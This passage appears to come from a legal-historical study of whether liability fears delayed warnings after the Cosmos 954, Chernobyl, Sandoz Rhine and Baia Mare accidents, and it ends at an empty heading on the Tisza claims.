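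Cosmos 954 entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's west coast, at 11:53 Greenwich time on 24 January, and scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The best record of the exchanges that followed is Canada's statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). On the day of re-entry, a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa that his government was surprised it had not been notified, and asked urgently about the reactor. The ambassador replied that his government had expected re-entry on that date and had thought some parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands. He said there should be no sizeable hazard because the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry, and he offered to send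 specialists. Canada declined the offer and repeated its questions on 27 January, then in writing on 8 February, 28 February and 13 April.

The Canadians wanted to know how much fuel there was, what it was made of, how the designers had shielded it and how widely the debris might spread. In a note of 21 March, the Soviet Union disclosed that the reactor ran on enriched uranium and had a beryllium reflector. It did not give much more information until its note of 31 May, more than four months after the crash.

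By then crews had been searching the Arctic since January, in cold that repeatedly disabled their instruments. They had collected more than a hundred radioactive fragments, weighing 65 kilograms in all, by the end of March. Canada reported that some were lethally radioactive, so the ambassador's assurances had been wrong.

### What Canada spent, claimed and received

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash. It divided the operation into two phases:

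| Phase | Cost (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Schwartz and Berlin, two Canadian lawyers, explain in *After the Fall* (1982) that Canada claimed less than half of its costs because it included only incremental ones. It did not charge for people and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Canada also left out interest and the cost of American help, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars, but it reserved the right to claim for damage discovered later.

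The two governments negotiated in February, June and November 1980. The first session came just over a year after the claim, by which time Canada could insist on a commission. That possibility gave the Soviet side a reason to talk, though the timing may have been a coincidence. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half of the claim and about 21 per cent of what Canada had spent.

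The agreement, which the United Nations space office (UNOOSA) publishes as *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), has three short articles. They settle "all matters connected with the disintegration" and mention neither fault nor the Convention. Canada had based its claim on the Convention, and governments often settle a legal claim without conceding the law behind it. Pietkiewicz therefore goes too far in concluding from these omissions that the Convention has never really been used and that its provisions are "dead". But because the agreement contains no such concession, the settlement is weak evidence of what a commission would have awarded.

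A commission might well have awarded less than the full claim. Nobody was hurt, and the debris fell mostly on wilderness. For the Convention to cover the cleanup, Canada had to argue that radioactive debris that made land unfit for use was "damage to property". It also claimed that the satellite's entry alone violated Canadian sovereignty, an argument that Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak.

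### Soviet statements as Canadian evidence

In its claim, Canada used Soviet statements made since the crash. To prove that the debris came from Cosmos 954, it cited a statement that Academician Fedorov, a Soviet representative, had made to a United Nations subcommittee on 14 February 1978. It also cited the Soviet note of 31 May, which accepted that debris found in the Northwest Territories came from the satellite. Canada called both "admissions". It took its description of the reactor from the note of 21 March.

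Canada acknowledged that the note of 31 May had also helped it decide what to do about the contamination. The Soviet Union had therefore answered a safety question and supplied evidence against itself in the same note. The Convention did not prevent Canada from using the note for both purposes.

In this case, the Soviet statements added little to what Canada could prove without them. The United States had tracked the satellite as it fell, one fragment bore Cyrillic lettering, and a Canadian laboratory had tested the debris. Canada did not have to show why the satellite had failed, so the only real dispute was over the damage.

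In its argument about damage, Canada said that by giving no warning and answering late, the Soviet Union had "failed to minimize the deleterious results" of the crash. But Canada claimed no separate sum for this failure, only its operating costs. It would have been hard to show that a Soviet warning would have reduced those costs, because the Americans had already warned Canada. The statement of claim mentions the American offer of help minutes after re-entry but not the American warning six days earlier.

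The complaint about late answers was stronger. Search crews had looked for craters at least a metre deep, which theorists expected the reactor core to leave, but found none. A preliminary report in September 1978 concluded that the core had burned up into tiny particles. Prompt technical data might have shortened the search, although Canadian officials would have been rash to rely on Soviet assurances alone once dangerous fragments had turned up.

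### Secrecy or fear of a claim?

In terms of the previous section's decision model, the victims had a high chance of proving their case whether or not the Soviet government warned them. If Soviet officials thought about compensation at all, they had more reason to give a warning than to keep quiet.

Military secrecy fits the Soviet government's conduct better than fear of foreign claims does. TASS described the satellite as part of a programme for the "exploration and use of outer space", and the government did not publicly acknowledge that it was in trouble until the day it fell. A government worried only about foreign claims would have had less reason to withhold this from its own public. It gave other countries no advance warning either, except in reply to American questions. CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978) remarks that "Moscow was consistent and did not warn anybody".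 According to Pietkiewicz, Soviet military intelligence discussed sending special forces to Canada to collect the fragments in secret, but dropped the idea.

Soviet officials were most open with the Americans, who already knew roughly what the satellite was. The United States was also a possible claimant, since its trackers expected re-entry somewhere over North America. This openness is hard to explain if the Soviets feared claims, but easy to explain if they wanted to avoid telling anyone who did not already know. Soviet experts also hoped that the debris would fall in the ocean. If it had, they would have lost nothing by staying silent, and a warning would have publicised the reactor needlessly.

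The United States was bound by the same Convention when its space station Skylab fell over the Indian Ocean and Australia in July 1979. Skylab was a civilian craft with no reactor, and its decline was public knowledge. Days before it came down, NASA's general counsel said there was "no question" that the United States would pay for any damage it caused. Nobody reported any harm, and Australia made no claim. Liability was as strict as it had been for Cosmos 954, so strict liability cannot by itself explain the Soviet silence.

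The United States would have owed nothing for damage caused by Cosmos 954, but it also did not tell its own public or, at first, most other governments about the danger. Its officials feared panic and could not say where the satellite would land. Spain and South Korea resented being left out. The Canadian government praised the Americans, although some in the Canadian press thought they had told Canada too late.

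There is some evidence that the prospect of a claim affected what Soviet officials said after the crash. Under the 1968 agreement, a launching state pays for the recovery of objects that it asks for, and the embassy repeatedly said that it had no interest in the recovered objects. On 28 February Canada announced that it would make a claim. A Soviet note of 31 May argued that radiation levels were generally safe and that the Soviet Union would have called off such a search at once, which would be a good defence against a bill for searching. But that note was also the fullest answer Canada received, so the announcement did not stop the Soviet Union from answering.

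### Later satellites and the 1992 principles

The Soviet Union suspended launches of these satellites until April 1980 and added a system to eject the reactor core so that it would burn up more completely. Pietkiewicz attributes the change to the accident and the scandal. The change came a year before the settlement, so the payment cannot have prompted it, though the pending claim may have contributed.

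The new system was soon needed, when Cosmos 1402 failed on 28 December 1982 and its reactor could not be raised to the higher orbit. The core separated as intended. The main body came down over the Indian Ocean in January 1983, as The Harvard Crimson reported from a Pentagon announcement, and the core burned up over the South Atlantic on 7 February. Cosmos 1900 stopped responding to ground control in April 1988, but an automatic system raised its reactor to a safe orbit at the end of September, days before the satellite was predicted to fall. Soviet state media acknowledged both failures while parts of the satellites were still in orbit, which they had not done in 1978. The Convention had not changed since then, but the reactors were no longer secret.

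In December 1992 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in outer space. They are not binding, but they include a duty to warn, which the Convention lacks. If a malfunctioning spacecraft might bring radioactive material back to Earth, the launching state should inform the states concerned in good time. It should give its name, the data needed to predict where the debris will fall, and the type, amount and likely form of the nuclear fuel. Canada had asked for much the same information. The launching state should also send the information to the Secretary-General, update it more often as re-entry approaches, and respond promptly to further questions.

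Under the same principles, compensation includes properly documented costs of search, recovery and cleanup, and of help from other countries, so Canada could have added the American costs to its claim. Like the Convention, the principles do not prevent a victim from using the launching state's warning as evidence. A state that follows them closely therefore identifies itself as the liable party before any damage occurs. Governments could probably accept this more easily for satellites than for factories, because other countries track satellites and the owner can seldom deny ownership. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents had already covered reactors wherever they were.

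### Claims since Cosmos 954

No state is publicly known to have brought another formal claim under the Convention. In 2009 a defunct Russian satellite struck a working American one, and *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2009) called this the first time since Cosmos 954 that the Convention might be officially invoked. The collision happened in orbit, so any claim would have required proof of fault.

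Debris has continued to reach the ground. Parts of a SpaceX spacecraft landed on Australian farmland in 2022 but apparently led to no formal claim between governments. In 2024 a piece of discarded equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Florida. The family sought compensation directly from NASA because the Convention does not cover damage that a launching state causes to its own nationals.

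## Did fear of claims delay the Chernobyl warning, and why do the 1986 treaties omit liability?

Eight years after Cosmos 954 came down in Canada, the Soviet government again had to decide what to tell its neighbours about a reactor accident, this time at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The 1972 space treaty did not apply, the Soviet Union had joined neither treaty on civil liability for nuclear damage, and no treaty obliged it to report the accident.

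### Three days in April

Dworaczek's *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* (2020), a Polish study of Soviet party and ministry files, supplies most of these dates:

| Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | Reactor 4 explodes during a safety test. |
| 26 April, morning | The plant's managers report that the reactor is intact. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, telephones Mikhail Gorbachev, who calls a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for Monday. |
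| 27 April, about 7 a.m. | A government commission at the site tells Moscow that the damage is far worse. |
| 27 April, afternoon | The head of the state weather and environment agency predicts that other countries will detect the fallout. Buses evacuate more than 44,000 people from the nearby town of Pripyat. |
| 28 April | Sweden and Poland detect raised radiation. Soviet television announces the accident in the evening. |
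| 29 April | Foreign governments receive the first official message. |
| 6 May | Soviet officials hold a press conference open to foreign reporters. |
| 14 May | Gorbachev speaks about the accident on television. |

Sweden first noticed the radiation when a worker at a nuclear power plant set off a detector's alarm. Sweden checked the plant, then found high readings at monitoring stations across the country. Its diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. That evening a Polish deputy prime minister telephoned Ryzhkov, who confirmed that there had been an accident but gave no details.

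The television announcement was the twenty-first item on the evening news. Viewers learned that an accident had damaged a reactor, that victims were receiving help and that the government had appointed a commission. They heard nothing about deaths, radiation levels or the evacuation.

Ignorance explains most of the silence in roughly the first thirty hours. The plant managers' instruments could not register the true radiation level, and the managers insisted that only water tanks had exploded. The energy ministry passed on their version, together with the health ministry's opinion that nobody needed to leave Pripyat. The commission corrected this on Sunday morning, and by early afternoon the party leadership had the forecast that the fallout would be detected abroad. By then Moscow knew enough to warn its neighbours, but it took about two more days to send them an official message, and that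 delay has to be explained by motive rather than ignorance.

### Panic, prestige or claims?

The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published part of the working record of Monday's Politburo meeting in English as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986). Gorbachev wanted a statement without delay, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, who as ambassador in Washington had answered American questions about Cosmos 954, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". He also suggested giving special information to friendly countries, because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should be informed first. Nobody in these excerpts mentions compensation.

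Dworaczek concludes that the Soviet leadership at first underestimated the accident and then feared panic. That fear also explains why the May Day parades went ahead in Kyiv, with children taking part, although officials knew that radiation exceeded permitted levels. Gorbachev admitted this twenty years later. Dworaczek adds that the nuclear industry, which had hidden earlier mishaps and wanted to keep its reputation for safety, may also have played a part.

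Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament who copied secret party minutes in 1991, judges the leaders more harshly. Her essay for the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) calls the deception as vast as the catastrophe. According to the minutes, the health ministry had raised the permitted exposure tenfold by 8 May, and by 12 May hospitals held more than 10,000 people, whom they soon began to discharge in large numbers. Her evidence and Dworaczek's conflict less than their tones suggest, because his explanation of innocent error covers the first day and a half, while most of her documents concern what officials did in May, when they could no longer claim not to know.

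Moscow told foreign governments more than it told its own citizens, which also counts against fear of claims as an explanation for the delay. On 29 April a Politburo group approved one text for the leaders of capitalist countries and another for socialist ones, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986). Dworaczek found that Moscow told foreign governments, but not Soviet citizens, that radiation was spreading in several directions and exceeded permitted levels. A government worried mainly about foreign claimants would have had reason to do the opposite. The party later ordered regular briefings for socialist ambassadors and only occasional ones for Western ambassadors. That order is weak evidence either way, because it fits Cold War habit but would also fit a fear of claims, since Soviet allies were unlikely to make any.

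In its message of 29 April, Moscow told foreign governments that the higher radiation levels did not call for special measures to protect people, a statement that could have helped it defend against a claim. It had taken a similar position on Cosmos 954 in 1978, after Canada announced a claim. But a government that was merely embarrassed would have said the same, and in 1986 no one had yet made a claim.

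Soviet officials' later admissions also suggest that they were not guarding against lawsuits. That summer they announced that operators had broken safety rules by switching off the emergency cooling system during an experiment. Because the state ran the plant, this amounted to admitting that its own staff had been careless. Officials were less open about the reactor's design. Savranskaya (2020), in the document collection *Top Secret Chernobyl*, reports that the head of the investigating commission told the Politburo on 3 July that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous" by design. A foreign claimant could have based a case on either fault. Blaming the operators protected the designers and the other reactors of the same type, which the country still needed for electricity.

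Under the decision model, Chernobyl is a poor test of whether liability deters warnings. The harm was easy to trace, so silence offered the Soviet Union little protection, and no court was likely to make it pay, so potential damages gave it little reason either to warn or to stay silent. Some officials may still have feared claims, and many of the relevant papers were still closed when Dworaczek wrote, but the documents released so far give other reasons for the delay and do not mention fear of claims.

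### Claims without a court

The claims came after the announcement. *The Chernobyl Accident*, Malone's 1987 law review article, lists the early ones. Less than two weeks after the explosion, an Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union for $730 in an Italian court. A Belgian farmer promised to sue for $1,500. On 15 May the European Parliament called on Moscow to compensate Western European farmers. In July the US state of Oregon said it would bill Moscow $73,000, the cost of testing the state's air, water and vegetables.

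West Germany made the most substantial demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Chernobyl Secrecy Fallout* (1986) reported that it planned to spend about $90 million compensating farmers who could not sell their produce, and that an official threatened to go to the International Court of Justice if Moscow refused to pay. Chancellor Helmut Kohl criticised Gorbachev for ignoring compensation in his television speech. TASS called this impudence and said Bonn had forgotten its own "irredeemable debt" for the Second World War.

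No state pursued a claim to judgment, and the Soviet Union paid nothing. A weak case on breach hardly explains this, because the state itself ran the plant, Moscow plainly knew of the danger by the afternoon of 27 April, and the duty to warn in Corfu Channel did not depend on a treaty. Dworaczek notes that the Soviet Union had formally violated no convention, but that rules out a breach only if treaties are the sole source of the duty.

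The obstacle to a claim was finding a court that could decide it. The Soviet Union had not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so West Germany could not carry out its threat. Malone points out that even a state that won would have had to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Farmers suing in their own courts faced foreign states' immunity, and then the problem of collecting any damages. Swedish officials studied the possibility of a suit and thought it unlikely.

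Proving compensable damage would also have been difficult. Most losses outside the Soviet Union came from food that people could not sell because of official bans or public alarm, and Malone observes that international law does not ordinarily compensate purely economic loss. The European Community's import ban cost Poland a million dollars in May alone, and it is not obvious how much of that loss to attribute to the reactor and how much to the ban.

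Soviet officials argued that foreign governments and newspapers had exaggerated the danger and that some precautions were excessive. In a speech on 14 May, Gorbachev called Western coverage and government statements "a mountain of lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. In September the Soviet government told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a future treaty could make states liable for nuclear harm abroad. But it wanted the same treaty to cover losses caused by false reports and unjustified restrictions.

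The Soviet argument had some merit, since each government chose its own limits for food and some were stricter than others. But Moscow was in a weak position to make it, because governments have to be cautious when they have not been told what a reactor has released or how long the release will last. Gorbachev claimed in the same speech that his government had released the facts as quickly as it learned them. The report of 27 April, which predicted that the radiation would be detected abroad, contradicts him. A few days after the speech Pravda, the party newspaper, acknowledged that information had come late.

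Britain hesitated to claim compensation because of its own pollution, not because of Soviet conduct. Its agriculture minister explained in June that the government was considering a claim but feared the precedent, because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain. On 10 July Britain formally reserved its right to compensation. Eleven days later a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons, according to Hansard (1986), that Britain would present any claim only after assessing the full extent of the damage. It never presented one. A claim, unlike a reservation of rights, might have helped to establish that states must pay for airborne pollution that crosses their borders.

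### What the Early Notification Convention requires

The main legal response to Chernobyl was the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted at a special session of the IAEA on 26 September 1986. According to Novotná and Handrlica's *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, it applies when three conditions are met. An accident must involve a listed facility or activity of a state party, or of persons or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state.

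Officials therefore need not wait for fallout to reach another country before sending a warning. But the text gives no figure for how much radiation triggers the duty to warn, so in practice the state where the accident happens decides whether the duty applies.

The list of facilities covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines and satellites. It also covers plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. Finally, it includes the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and research, and the use of radioisotopes to power spacecraft.

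The duty to report does not cover nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents if they wish, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. Governments accepted a legal duty to report accidents at civilian and military reactors but made only a political promise about warheads. Military secrecy is a more likely reason for this difference than liability, since fallout from a warhead would do the same damage to a neighbour's farms as fallout from a reactor.

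When the duty applies, the state must at once notify the countries that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the IAEA, and it must notify the IAEA itself. This first message covers the nature, time and exact location of the accident. The state must then promptly send whatever further information would help to limit the harm, including:

- the facility involved, and the assumed or established cause of the accident so far as it bears on the release;
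- the quantity, composition and height of the release, and how it is likely to behave over time;
- the weather and water conditions needed to predict where it will go;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures it has taken or plans to take.

If Moscow had followed this list in April 1986, Sweden would have had most of the information it needed. The list also includes much of what a claimant would need, above all the cause of the accident. A state that has not established the cause must report the one it assumes. At that stage its officials are most likely to be guessing, and they may later regret what they reported.

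The Convention does little to ease the fear of claims. Article 5 lets recipients use the information without restriction unless the notifying state provides it in confidence. Even then, the Convention does not rule out treating the notification as an admission of fault or citing it in a claim. A government that gives a warning therefore relies on confidentiality, which is awkward when the warning is meant to tell people in neighbouring countries what to do.

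### Why the treaties leave liability out

The Convention contains no rule on who pays for an accident, partly because negotiators had no agreed text on what a state owes its neighbours after one. The International Law Commission had been unable to resolve that question since 1978. Negotiators did have existing texts on notification and assistance. The IAEA's members had abandoned a draft treaty on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s as unattainable. They returned to the subject after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but they expected a binding treaty to take too long and began with guidelines. The IAEA issued these in 1984 and 1985, and they covered which events to report, what information to exchange and how to arrange help. After Chernobyl, governments replaced the guidelines with two binding treaties in four months, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International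 Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

Lack of time cannot fully explain the omission, because the same negotiators wrote detailed rules on claims into the second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency. Under Article 10, a state that asks for help may not sue the helpers for deaths, injuries or damage they cause on its territory while helping. It must also deal with claims that others bring against them, and compensate them for their own casualties and lost equipment. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. When it joins, a state can opt out of these rules or refuse to apply them in cases of gross negligence.

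The Assistance Convention's liability rules cover harm done during a rescue and do not settle who pays for the accident itself. They were easier to agree on because any government could imagine sending or receiving a rescue team. Liability for accidents divides governments more predictably, between those that run many reactors and those downwind of them. The convention also shows that its drafters understood how fear of claims can deter people, because it protects foreign engineers who might otherwise hesitate to help. It gives no similar protection to governments that might hesitate to warn others of an accident.

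Governments had avoided liability in the same way seven years earlier, in the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. Most of Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States joined the Convention, which deals largely with acid rain. Article 8 lists the information they are to exchange, including how much damage can be attributed to pollution from abroad. The drafters added a footnote to that item stating that the Convention contains no rule on state liability for damage.

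The footnote rules out the argument that the treaty itself creates a right to payment, but it does not cancel claims under general international law or forbid using the shared figures in a claim. Its position beside the figures for damage suggests that governments recognized such figures might be used to demand payment, though the text gives no reason for the footnote. The Early Notification Convention has nearly the same effect without a footnote because it does not mention liability.

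Britain's worry about acid rain shows why many governments could accept treaties that omitted liability. A rule making the Soviet Union pay for Chernobyl would have been hard to confine to that accident, or even to reactors. Insisting on liability could plausibly also have driven away the Soviet Union, without which the notification treaty would have been of little use in 1986. This second explanation is an inference, however, and Gorbachev had already called on 14 May for an international conference and a larger role for the IAEA. By September his government was prepared to discuss liability, though on terms that suited it.

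### What the bargain delivered

Leaving out liability may have been necessary for agreement on the 1986 treaties, which came quickly. The notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion, and the assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987. By contrast, reform of the rules on what nuclear operators owe victims went on for more than a decade. This comparison exaggerates how much omitting liability sped up agreement, because the notification treaty also had a ready-made text and placed little burden on states that expected never to need it.

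The record since then is less impressive. In early March 1987 monitors in five Western European countries detected raised radiation, and West Germany suspected an accident at a Soviet nuclear plant. TASS called the charge a "provocative fabrication", but West German officials did not change their minds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Denounces Reports of Soviet Radiation Leak*. When a treaty relies on the state of origin to report its own accidents, neighbouring states cannot use it to settle such a dispute.

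Something similar happened in the autumn of 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no government sent a notification. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so a state could argue that it had no duty to notify. In both cases, neighbouring countries learned of the release from their own instruments, as Sweden had in 1986.

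Nobody can tell from such episodes whether liability contributed to the silence, because a state that sends a notification admits the accident to its own public and its nuclear customers as well as to possible claimants. The Convention offers no reward for doing so. The treaty has been more useful as the basis for the IAEA's warning system. The agency runs a centre that receives and passes on warnings around the clock, has published a manual on how to send them since 1989, and also handles events outside the treaty's strict scope.

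Novotná and Handrlica point out that the Convention also lacks a rule for a plant that one party occupies on another's territory, though it covers accidents in wartime. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. The Convention's reference to persons under a state's "jurisdiction or control" could put the duty to warn on Russia, whose state nuclear company took over the plant. Each government would probably blame the other for an accident there, and a warning that named a cause would become evidence in that dispute.

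Neither 1986 treaty released anyone from a claim, so Chernobyl's victims outside the Soviet Union kept whatever legal rights they had. But they lost a chance to obtain a liability rule while governments were alarmed enough to negotiate quickly, and taxpayers in their own countries bore much of the cost of the damage. It is doubtful that they could have obtained such a rule, because many of the governments whose agreement was needed were polluters themselves.

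A duty to warn would have helped some affected countries more than a right to claim compensation. Poland gave iodine to about 18.5 million people, 10.5 million of them children, to keep radioactive iodine out of their thyroid glands. The treatment works best before exposure or within hours of it. Polish monitors had not yet raised the alarm on the Sunday afternoon when the Soviet party leadership received the forecast that other countries would detect the fallout. A telephone call to Warsaw that day would have given doctors more time to distribute the iodine.

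## How did late warnings and compensation interact in the Sandoz and Baia Mare river spills?

Six months after Chernobyl, a warehouse fire near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine, which carried them past France and West Germany to the Netherlands. This time the installation belonged to a private company, the Swiss chemical maker Sandoz, and a treaty required a warning. Under a 1976 convention on chemical pollution of the Rhine, Switzerland had to inform its neighbours without delay of any accident that might seriously endanger the water. Any of these countries could take a dispute to arbitration if talks failed. In January 2000 a gold plant at Baia Mare, in Romania, spilled cyanide that crossed into Hungary. Sandoz paid its foreign victims, but there is no public record that Hungary recovered anything from the Romanian plant or its owners.

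### The fire at Schweizerhalle

Police investigators thought the Sandoz fire probably began when warehousemen shrink-wrapped a pigment with a blowtorch and did not notice it smouldering. *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (Giger, 2009), by a chemist who worked on the aftermath, reports that the fire was discovered shortly after midnight on 1 November 1986. The firefighters could have let the building burn down, but a neighbouring warehouse held phosgene, a poison gas, so they drenched the fire and put it out by 3:40 a.m. At least 10,000 cubic metres of water ran into the Rhine, mostly through a drain meant for clean cooling water. It carried about 30 tonnes of pesticides and 200 kilograms of mercury compounds, according to *The Rhine* (ICPR, 2016), a background paper by the Rhine states' joint river commission.

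Sandoz had carelessly stored chemicals in a warehouse it had built for machinery, without adding adequate smoke detectors or sprinklers. Time's *A Proud River Runs Red* adds that Sandoz officials had decided not to act on some safety recommendations an insurance company had made five years earlier.

The Basel authorities sounded sirens that night and told residents to stay indoors, but the countries downstream got no general alert for about 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Admit Delay in Rhine Toxic Spill Alert* reported that Switzerland conceded the delay on 12 November at a meeting with its neighbours' environment ministers. Basel officials said that the international alarm centre at Mannheim, in West Germany, had assured them it knew of the spill hours before the centre raised the alarm, but they did not explain the misunderstanding. The Dutch government received no official notice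 until shortly before the pollution reached its border, according to EBSCO's *Pesticide Poisons the Rhine River*. Sandoz first informed the waterworks along the river on 3 November.

The one-day delay in warning probably did less damage than it might have, because the Rhine carried the poison slowly. The poison took about a week to reach Bad Honnef, near Bonn, some 480 kilometres downstream, so waterworks there still had several days to close their intakes. An earlier warning would not have saved the eels, because they could not be moved.

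The information Sandoz gave out mattered more. The company first said that a harmless dye had turned the Rhine red. The dye was harmless, but Sandoz used it to mark highly toxic mercury compounds. The company then amended its list of the warehouse's contents several times, and did not report until 18 November that the building had also held 1.9 tonnes of endosulfan, an insecticide. Giger notes that endosulfan was the only one of the chemicals known to be acutely toxic at the concentrations in which the eels died, and that nobody measured how much of it was in the river. The late disclosure may be why nobody measured it, since the main wave of poison had already reached the Dutch border by 18 November.

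Sandoz had an obvious motive to play down what it had spilled, but its mistakes could have been innocent. Its stock records were in poor order, so it may not have known what it had stored.

Fish died along more than 400 kilometres of the Rhine. A West German official counted about 150,000 dead eels by 5 November, and a week later the press put the loss at half a million fish and eels. Waterworks stopped drawing from the river, tankers supplied drinking water to 25,000 people in a town on the middle Rhine, and breweries in Düsseldorf stopped production. Giger thinks, in retrospect, that filtration through the riverbank would have removed the chemicals before they reached the tap. The waterworks could hardly have relied on that at the time, because the list of chemicals was still changing.

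The testing also exposed a second polluter. Officials found atrazine, a weedkiller that Sandoz had not stored in the warehouse, and traced it to Ciba-Geigy, another Basel company. Ciba-Geigy had released about 0.4 tonnes through treatment plants without reporting it. Some suspected that it had used the disaster as cover, but Giger rejects this because the discharge began days before the fire. Nobody had been looking for the spill, and the decision model predicts silence when the chance of being traced is low.

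### Who paid for the Rhine

At the meeting on 12 November, the Swiss interior minister, Alphons Egli, said that his country was ready to discuss damage claims and hoped to settle them without legal action. When the ministers met again in Rotterdam on 19 December, Switzerland promised to pass foreign claims on to Sandoz "without acknowledging any legal obligation", as Handl put it in *Remarks By Gunther Handl* (1987).

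Individuals submitted about 1,100 claims, according to García Elorrio's *La privatización de las reclamaciones internacionales por daño transfronterizo ambiental* (2012). Government agencies in the affected countries collected the claims and forwarded them to Sandoz. The company and its insurer paid more than 36 million German marks to Switzerland, France, West Germany and the Netherlands. Swissinfo gives a somewhat higher total, 43 million Swiss francs. A minority of writers, including Julio Barboza of the International Law Commission, believe Switzerland also contributed. García Elorrio replies that any such payment was voluntary and does not change who was treated as responsible.

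A claim against Switzerland would have been unusually strong. Switzerland had admitted the delay, which pointed to a breach of the duty to warn, and the state of the warehouse pointed to a breach of the convention's article on safe storage. The lack of a court had protected the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. Any neighbour could have demanded arbitration with Switzerland, but none did.

García Elorrio lists reasons why governments avoid such claims, including diplomatic courtesy and the thought that they may cause the next accident themselves. Both fit the Rhine, where Switzerland's neighbours also had chemical plants. West Germany had another reason not to bring a claim, because a tribunal examining the lost day would also have examined what happened at Mannheim.

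People on the Rhine were also used to suing the polluter. In the 1970s a Dutch plant grower sued a French potash mine for polluting the river with salt. The European Court of Justice held in 1976 that victims could sue either where the polluter operated or where the damage occurred, and a Rotterdam court later applied the Trail Smelter principle to the mining company. The mine produced 44 per cent of the river's chloride pollution, yet no state brought a claim against France.

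Because Sandoz compensated people for the spill, nobody had to work out how much of the harm came from the fire and how much from the late warning. Switzerland therefore paid nothing for the late warning, and its neighbours had no financial reason to investigate it.

### The cyanide spill at Baia Mare

The Aurul plant at Baia Mare used cyanide to extract gold from mining waste. Esmeralda Exploration, an Australian company, owned half of it, and the Romanian state owned the other half through the mining company Remin. On 30 January 2000, the dam of the plant's waste pond gave way after snow and ice had raised the pond's level. About 100,000 cubic metres of waste escaped. edie's *Urgent action needed to prevent another Baia Mare disaster* estimates that it contained 50 to 100 tonnes of cyanide. The waste flowed through the Lapus and Somes rivers into the Tisza, in Hungary, and then down the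 Danube to the Black Sea.

A European Union task force blamed the design of the dams, poor monitoring of their construction and operation, and weather that was severe but not exceptional, according to a summary by the WISE Uranium Project. ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, records major leaks on the dyke two months before the spill.

Aurul reported the spill to the environmental protection agency in Baia Mare, but the message took about ten more hours to reach the local Romanian water authority. This delay mattered most to the people living closest to the plant, because the polluted water reached them first.

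The United Nations sent experts to Romania, Hungary and Yugoslavia from 23 February to 6 March at the three countries' request, according to UNEP/OCHA's *Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare Romania* (2000). The experts considered the exchange of information between the governments timely. If they were right, the warning crossed the border faster than it had on the Rhine in 1986, even though the Rhine commission was decades old by then and the Danube countries had founded theirs only in 1994.

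*From Schweizerhalle to Baia Mare*, by the American lawyer Schwabach, gives the fullest early account of the harm, based largely on press reports from the first weeks. A Hungarian station at Szolnok measured cyanide at more than 700 times the usual level. The Tisza supplied drinking water to two million Hungarians, so the authorities delivered distilled water to schools and hospitals. By 19 February workers had removed over 100 tonnes of dead fish, and the Tisza was almost lifeless from the Somes to the Danube.

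Esmeralda's chairman, Brett Montgomery, said that Hungary had "grossly exaggerated" the damage, and suggested that a natural rise in salinity or muddiness might have killed the fish. A Hungarian spokesman answered that a carpet of dead fish five kilometres long was floating down the river. Montgomery's explanation was not credible, but it was fair to ask how much of the harm the cyanide had caused. ARIA notes that somebody may have used a great deal of bleach to neutralise the cyanide, which leaves the cause of the fish deaths unclear. Bleach used for that purpose would still be a consequence of the spill. Claimants faced a harder problem weeks later, when a zinc and lead mine at nearby Baia Borsa spilled more than 20,000 tonnes of sludge into the same river system. A claim for heavy metals in the riverbed would have had to separate the effects of the two spills.

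### Who paid for the Tisza

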